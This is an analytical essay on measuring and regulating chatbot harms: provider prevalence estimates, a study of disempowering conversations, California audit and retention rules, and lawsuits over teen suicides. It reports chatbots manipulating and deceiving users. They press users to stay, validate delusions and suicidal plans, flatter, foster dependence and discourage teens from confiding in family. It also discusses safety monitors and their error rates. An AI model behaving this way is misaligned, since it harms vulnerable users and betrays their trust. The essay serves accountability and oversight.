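With secure access, researchers run their own analyses inside the provider's systems and take away only totals. The provider could still leave out deleted accounts or mislabel the data. A regulator could catch some of this with test accounts, without anyone reading real users' messages. For example, it could run 200 test accounts for a month and count how often the chatbot asked each one to stay. It would reveal which accounts were tests only after the provider had handed over its own counts for every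 account. If the regulator counted 90 requests to stay and the provider reported 40 for those accounts, something would be wrong with the provider's statistics.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users show three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
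| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000, as the newsletter Platformer calculated. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

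To detect emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It developed its definitions with outside clinicians, but it doesn't publish an error rate for its detection system. It says some false alarms are unavoidable if the system is to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in method can greatly change the results because cases are rare.

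A weekly figure doesn't show whether users are having a bad week or have a lasting dependence. If the same 0.15% of users show heightened attachment every week for a year, a small group is in lasting trouble. If each week's cases are independent of the last, someone who uses ChatGPT every week has a 1 − 0.9985^52, or about 7.5%, chance of being counted at least once in a year, which would mean a large group has passing episodes. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by reporting how many users it flagged in at least three of four consecutive weeks, which would require keeping four yes-or-no marks per user and no text.

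OpenAI also estimated that a model update had cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. It gave no starting rate, so a regulator can't tell how many remained. When OpenAI wrote about sensitive conversations again in May 2026, it reported test results but no new estimates of how many users were affected. It had warned in October that future measurements might not be comparable. To follow a trend, a regulator would have to require the provider to run the old and new measurement methods side by side for a while.

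### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues (four researchers, two of them from Anthropic) looked for conversations that could weaken a person's judgement or autonomy. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's true values, so the team mostly rated the potential for each of these problems. For distorted beliefs, they rated it severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, and moderate if Claude failed to challenge a misperception. The letter about the smart meter would probably count as moderate.

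Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and wrote descriptions of the worrying ones. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The researchers could read about a pattern without reading the conversations themselves.

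Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Severe dependence, where a user seemed unable to function without the chatbot, appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. One group of users asked the chatbot about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages.

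They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so.

In conversations where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, the problem usually grew as the user sought confirmation, got it and built on it. This is the best evidence so far that escalating validation is common among harmful conversations in ordinary use, because the sample didn't depend on people coming forward. But the model judged the trend from its own descriptions of whole groups of conversations, and a group described as escalating may include some that didn't escalate.

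The ratings are less reliable than the large sample suggests. The team reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Anthropic also used its own model to rate its chatbot.

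Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations. If the man with the meter had opened a new chat for each message, the rating model would have processed six short exchanges separately, most of them harmless. The study gives a rate per conversation and OpenAI gives one per weekly user, so nobody can use the two figures to compare the companies. But Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the rating model. A regulator could ask every provider to apply the same instructions, though it would also have to specify which rating model to use.

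### What California's auditors will certify

SB 1119 requires independent audits. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy, a provider that already offers a chatbot to children needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, eighteen months after most of the law's duties begin. A provider that launches later needs an audit before the launch. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

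After the first audit, the provider needs another every two years. It also needs one before any major update that it finds, in its own risk assessment, to be more dangerous for children. A provider that finds no added risk could replace its model several times between audits.

The auditor reports whether the provider has set up policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. The report must cover how the provider tested its safeguards and any material departures from the law. An auditor could truthfully say that a provider followed all its procedures even if many children had come to depend on its chatbot. The law gives auditors access to the documentation they reasonably need but doesn't mention conversations. The provider may also restrict note-taking or require auditors to work on its premises.

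SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and only one requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. That version applies only if AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, fails to take effect by 1 January 2027. The governor has signed AB 1405, so the version without the perjury clause should apply. The official digest in CalMatters mentions the clause but not this condition.

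*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires registered auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, list any material gaps in the evidence they could get, and sign and date a statement that they followed the law. Listing the gaps could be valuable here, because an auditor who saw no long conversations would have to say so. However, the state won't issue registration numbers until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the first chatbot audits. Audits finished in 2028 would still have to be independent, but the more detailed rules appear not to apply to them.

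The June draft would have given outsiders much more information, as the table shows. Its contents come from the Assembly committee's analysis.

| | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, with some earlier audits |
| Attorney general receives | The full report | A summary; the full report only on request, "for cause" |
| Researchers receive | Anonymised, combined audit data | Nothing specified |
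| Public receives | Annual report by the attorney general | High-level summary by the provider |

Under the enacted law, the provider sends the attorney general the summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit. A responsible officer of the provider must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general may request the full report "for cause", a term the law doesn't define, and the provider may black out trade secrets and private information. The attorney general may have trouble finding a cause if the summary leaves out the worst findings, though a complaint from a parent or an employee could supply one.

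### Deleting after 48 hours

The June draft's privacy rules also conflicted with its safety rules. Unless a parent agreed otherwise, the chatbot would have run in an "ephemeral mode", in which the provider permanently deleted a child's conversations, interaction logs and personal input within 48 hours. Yet the draft required providers to assess risks using data from actual use, and to warn linked parents about risks of severe psychological harm. If a girl using this mode stopped mentioning her friends over ten weeks, the provider would never have had more than two days of her conversations at a time. Longer histories would have existed only for children whose parents had agreed to memory, and those children may not be typical.

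Even acute danger can take longer than 48 hours to become clear. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) describes a separate bill whose April version would make a chatbot pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours. If a boy wrote on Monday morning and again on Wednesday evening that he wanted to die, a provider that had deleted Monday's conversation within 48 hours would treat Wednesday's message as his first expression of crisis.

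A provider could delete the text of conversations and keep only daily counts. These might cover a child's minutes of use, her minutes after midnight, her attempts to leave and the number of replies asking her to stay. Suppose that in the first week she chats for 40 minutes a day, never after midnight, and the chatbot never asks her to stay. By the tenth week she chats for 110 minutes a day, 50 of them after midnight, and the chatbot asks her to stay on six of the nine occasions she tries to leave. An auditor could see that both her use and the chatbot's conduct had changed, without learning anything she had said. The draft would have needed an exception for these counts, because a provider could reasonably have read "interaction log" to include them.

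From July 2027, California will require chatbot providers to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22603* (2026). The number will be hard to interpret. It could double because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot got better at detecting them, or because it began referring the same users repeatedly.

Published totals can also reveal information about individuals, particularly in small groups. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that adding or removing any one person barely changes the likely result. A typical error of 10 would make little difference to a national count of 1,200 children but would make a count of 12 in one town useless. The noise protects people from readers of the statistics, but not from the provider, which still holds the counters.

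A provider could also keep scores for longer than the conversations themselves. Before the provider deletes a conversation, a judge model could rate how far the chatbot endorsed a false belief, on the 0 to 3 scale used earlier. If the weekly averages for a child's conversations were 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6, the provider would have good reason to investigate. It could delete the scores after three months. But the scores wouldn't show whether the chatbot was endorsing one growing delusion or several unrelated mistakes. A record linking a 15-year-old to high delusion scores may also be more sensitive than most of what she wrote.

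Nobody can recheck a score once the text is deleted, so reviewers would have to check a random sample within the 48 hours. At 20 conversations a day, they would check 7,300 a year. That would be enough to reveal an inaccurate judge model, but measuring a false alarm rate precisely enough for a very low legal limit would take about 38,000.

ChatGPT's temporary notes about earlier signs of danger work in a similar way. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note is wrong and the conversation no longer exists, the user can't prove it. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't record a growing dependence.

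Opt-in samples keep the full text of conversations, but only from people who agree to share them. Suppose 0.5% of users are dependent, and 2% of them agree, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only about 0.1% of the volunteers would then be dependent, a fifth of the true rate. Counters for all users would help detect this bias. If 8% of all users but only 2% of volunteers regularly chat after midnight, the auditor can give more weight to the volunteers who do. That still wouldn't correct for differences that the counters don't measure, such as shame.

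Combining the three would probably work best, with counters for everyone, short-lived scores for conversations on risky subjects, and full histories from volunteers. The counters would show where something was changing, and the histories would help explain why.

The enacted law dropped the 48-hour rule. Once a provider has notified a parent of an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep for at least three years the conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. It doesn't have to keep the months of ordinary conversation before them, though the problem may have started there. The law also limits the use of children's personal information to purposes such as providing the service and protecting users. To give children's transcripts to outside researchers, a provider would have to argue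 that safety required it.

### The case against monitoring

People who confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them may say less if they learn that a second system is scoring their conversations for delusion. Those with the most to hide may move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. The scores could leak, or a court could order the provider to hand them over in a custody dispute. A company that can detect loneliness could also use that ability to sell things to lonely people.

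Monitoring also tends to lead to people reading users' conversations. Under AB 1988, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the chatbot would stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the user's words in context. With the error rates used earlier for a judge model, moderators would open about seven harmless conversations for every real failure, so most of the private conversations they read would have been flagged by mistake.

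The providers of most of today's popular chatbots already have the conversations that a safety check would examine. Their models process every message, and their memory systems may keep notes for months. For these chatbots, a rule that forbade safety checks but allowed memory and personalisation would protect the company more than the user. But this doesn't justify making a provider keep text that it would otherwise delete.

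An auditor can often check compliance by examining the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. Counting how often a chatbot asks people to stay or claims to be sentient requires no judgement about anyone's mental health. Escalating validation is harder to measure, because an auditor can't interpret "you're right" without the message before it. The provider's software therefore has to process what the user wrote, but it doesn't have to store a judgement about the user or show the text to anyone.

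There is a good case for requiring every large provider to report counts of its chatbot's conduct, and a much weaker case for letting inspectors browse private conversations. Staff should read a conversation only with the user's consent or when someone may be in immediate danger, and the law should forbid any other use of the scores.

None of this would help much with the teenager who uses two companion chatbots. To add up her use, the companies would have to share a way of identifying her, which would create a central record of children's intimate habits. Her phone could instead add up the hours and show the total only to her. She could also choose to donate her histories from both chatbots for research.

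## Who can enforce such a rule, and what must they prove?

The same harmful conversation can lead to an inspection by a regulator, a lawsuit by a state or a lawsuit by the user. Each requires different evidence, and a user who sues usually has to prove the most.

| | Regulator | State attorney general | Injured user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Inspections and tests, if the law allows them | Demands for information, then court procedure | Her own chat history, then court procedure |
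| What needs proof | A breach of the rule | A breach of state law, such as a misleading claim about safety | A breach or a defective product, and harm that it caused her |
| Possible result | Fines, new conditions, loss of a licence | Penalties and court orders covering the state | Compensation, sometimes a court order |
| Main limit | Budget and expertise | Officials choose a few prominent cases | Cost, and the harm has already happened |

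The attorney general enforces New York's new law. Penalties could include damages, destruction of data and shutdown of the chatbot, according to ABC News. California's SB 243 relies instead on lawsuits by users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119. The minimum payment matters because harms such as lost sleep or lost friendships are hard to value in money, and few lawyers would take a case for a share of a small award.

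### How the Raine family built its case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. In the final exchange, as the complaint quotes it, ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was really asking about and mentioned a date he had set for his death, but still answered the question. The earlier messages therefore help the parents argue that the chatbot had access to the warning when it wrote the last replies.

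In their complaint, the parents also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They add that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, it helps show that a safer design was feasible.

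In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. Both sides are relying on the same transcript. The referrals would be a strong defence under a rule that required only referrals, but they don't rebut the allegation that other replies drew him away from the people who could have helped.

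So far the courts have ruled only on procedure, not on these allegations. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

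In their petition to group the cases, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going and constant availability. No single reply could prove this pattern.

The first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, filed in October 2024, concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died after forming a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families in these suits, kept Google and Character.AI's founders as defendants. The case later settled. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits. The litigation may have changed the product, but because the case settled, it produced no finding on what a chatbot can cause that other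 families could use.

### What the states have to prove

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and fostered dependence. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it.

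A state can often win penalties for a misleading claim without proving that the product caused a particular death. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the attorneys general sued separately so that each could use its own state's consumer law. Their model is New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in penalties over claims that Meta's platforms were safe for children. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

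A deception case may not change the chatbot, because the company could just stop making the claim or add a warning. That is probably one reason the states also want court-ordered safeguards, which Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) lists among their demands. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. The states could use this admission to show what the company knew, and OpenAI could use it to show that it told the public.

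OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor measure of use among the teenagers most at risk. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day and 5% spent 200, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

Florida sued first, in June 2026. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, and in September it asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A temporary order could matter more than the eventual penalty, because it could require changes to the chatbot while people are still using the version at issue.

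### When the user was already ill

A man with bipolar disorder is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His illness doesn't defeat the claim, because American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for harming an unusually fragile person, even if a healthier one would have been fine. But he has to show that the chatbot made him worse than he would otherwise have been.

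His chat history can show how his beliefs changed after particular replies, but only from the first message onwards. To show what he was like before, he would need medical records and witnesses, which the defence can use too. In the lawsuits over social media, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Some people with good claims will decide not to sue because they don't want to expose their families to that.

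Statistics help a regulator more than they help an individual user. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of psychotic crises among a million users from 1,000 a year to 1,500. It has caused 500 crises, but nobody can tell from the totals which ones. For each of the 1,500 people, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is one in three. A civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,500 would lose on that evidence alone. A regulator could act on the extra 500 crises, but a user needs evidence about her own case, such as a log in which the chatbot introduces a delusion she had never mentioned.

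Both sides can also cite the month-long trials, which found no average harm to wellbeing but were too small to detect rare crises.

### What did the provider know?

In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The gunman had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, but the presence of those messages on a server does not mean that anyone at the company had noticed them.

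OpenAI's position is harder to defend in the case of Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. The company had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert Canadian police. After the attack, it discovered that she had opened another account. OpenAI can hardly argue that it knew nothing about her. It is less clear whether it knew enough to have a duty to call the police, because most people who write about violence never commit any.

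A direct complaint is better evidence that a company knew about a problem than a flag is. Paul Hebert, who alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically over several months, says OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

One flag from an unreliable system proves little, but repeated flags are harder to excuse. A law could treat three self-harm flags for one user within 14 days (both numbers are invented) as notice to the provider, unless the provider can show that it reviewed them and responded. On the figures in the Raine complaint, OpenAI would have had notice in December 2024, about four months before Adam Raine died. The law would also have to require a working detection system.

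The Raines also claim strict product liability, which concerns whether the product was defective and doesn't depend on what the company knew about one person. OpenAI's tests of long conversations may matter more to that claim than whether anyone read Adam's conversations.

People harmed by someone else's chatbot use also can't download that person's chat history. One woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to hand the ex-boyfriend's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

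### One violation or 3,000?

Suppose a 15-year-old exchanges 3,000 messages with a companion chatbot over 60 days, in one daily session of just over three hours. The provider knows her age but has never built the break reminder that SB 243 requires. The law sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation.

The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 set penalties by a different unit, at up to $5,000 "per negligent violation, per child" and up to $15,000 if the violation was intentional. The table applies both to the same facts.

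| What counts as a violation | Violations for this child | SB 243 minimum | June draft, if negligent | June draft, 10,000 such children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing feature | 1 | $1,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $50 million |
| Each missed reminder | 60 | $60,000 | Up to $300,000 | Up to $3 billion |
| Each message | 3,000 | $3 million | Up to $15 million | Up to $150 billion |

Counting violations per child makes clear that harm to two children carries a larger penalty than harm to one, but someone still has to decide how many violations each child suffered.

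For reminders, the middle row is the most natural reading, because the duty arises once per session. Escalating validation has no equally obvious unit for counting violations. If the whole relationship is one violation, stopping after the first week doesn't reduce the provider's penalty. If every message counts, the penalty depends mostly on how much the user wrote, and a court would probably reduce it because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

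A legislature could instead count one violation for each user in each week that the pattern continues. The girl's 60 days cover parts of nine weeks, so at $1,000 a week the provider would owe $9,000. That gives the provider a reason to stop, without making the penalty enormous because a lonely teenager wrote long messages. The statute has to specify what counts as one violation, or the parties will spend the first years of litigation arguing about it.

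### Speech or product design?

The First Amendment objection to chatbot rules can rest on the rights of people, even if chatbots have none. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the committee's analysis quotes, thinks a chatbot has no such rights but accepts that restricting its output could violate those of human beings. A company may express its views through how it trains a model, and users may have a right to receive the replies.

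In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial choices even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection might weaken as an AI system makes more of the decision. That could make chatbots easier to regulate, since no employee chooses the words of a reply. But a company that carefully trains its model to express particular views has a better claim to that protection.

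The usual reply is that these laws regulate the design of a product. The Florida judge in the Setzer case rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the family proceed on a product liability theory. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the Tech Justice Law Project overstates it by summarising it as a ruling that the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

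Courts have accepted a similar distinction for social media. Section 230, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles ruled that it doesn't apply unless plaintiffs are trying to hold a platform liable for allowing content to exist (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). When Meta argued again before trial in one of those cases that Section 230 barred the claims, she referred it to her earlier rulings (*Minute Order* (2026)). A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. Section 230 is an awkward defence for chatbot providers anyway, because their own models write the replies.

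The design argument is much stronger for some chatbot rules than for others. A time limit or a default memory setting applies whatever the chatbot writes. An inspector has to read the chatbot's words and judge what they mean to enforce New York's ban on flattery, so a court is more likely to treat it as a restriction on speech. The illustrative clause on false health claims would be even harder to defend, because it would require a company to give the evidence against any claim that a government agency had listed as false, and it would cover conversations with adults.

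### Challenges to state laws

CCIA, the trade association that objected to New York's bill, was one of the groups that brought the *Moody* litigation, so it would be an experienced challenger. A challenger could ask a court to block the law before anyone enforces it. The judge would then have to decide without a record of how the attorney general interprets "flattery".

The federal government has also tried to rein in state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. It also called for a federal law to override them, except on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI have sued Colorado, alleging constitutional flaws in its general AI law, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That case doesn't concern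 Colorado's chatbot law.

Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, says members of Congress have introduced more than 150 bills on AI and that most have not had a committee vote. The exception for child safety would help most current chatbot laws, but not a rule that protects adults such as the man with the smart meter. Depending on its wording, a federal override might also spare the eight states' lawsuits, which rest on consumer laws that apply to every industry.

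### Should passing an audit protect a provider?

A provider that searches hard for harmful conversations creates evidence that a plaintiff can use to show what the provider knew. Without some protection, its lawyers may advise it to search less. A provider that pays for a demanding audit and fixes what the auditor finds also has a fair claim to better treatment than one that never looked.

Giving full immunity to providers that pass an audit would be a mistake. California's auditors may approve a provider without reading any long conversations, and even a good statistical test can pass a chatbot that breaks the rule. If an auditor wrongly approved a chatbot that then harmed a child, immunity would prevent the child's family from recovering damages from the provider. The June draft of SB 1119 instead made its remedies cumulative, so that they added to a user's rights under other laws.

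A narrower protection could remove punitive damages and the higher penalty for intentional violations. It would cover only the version and behaviour the auditor had tested, and would end if the provider failed to address a problem revealed by its own flags or by complaints. A provider that hid evidence from its auditor would lose the protection altogether. An injured user could still recover actual losses. Under the June draft's figures, with one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would fall from $150 million to $50 million.
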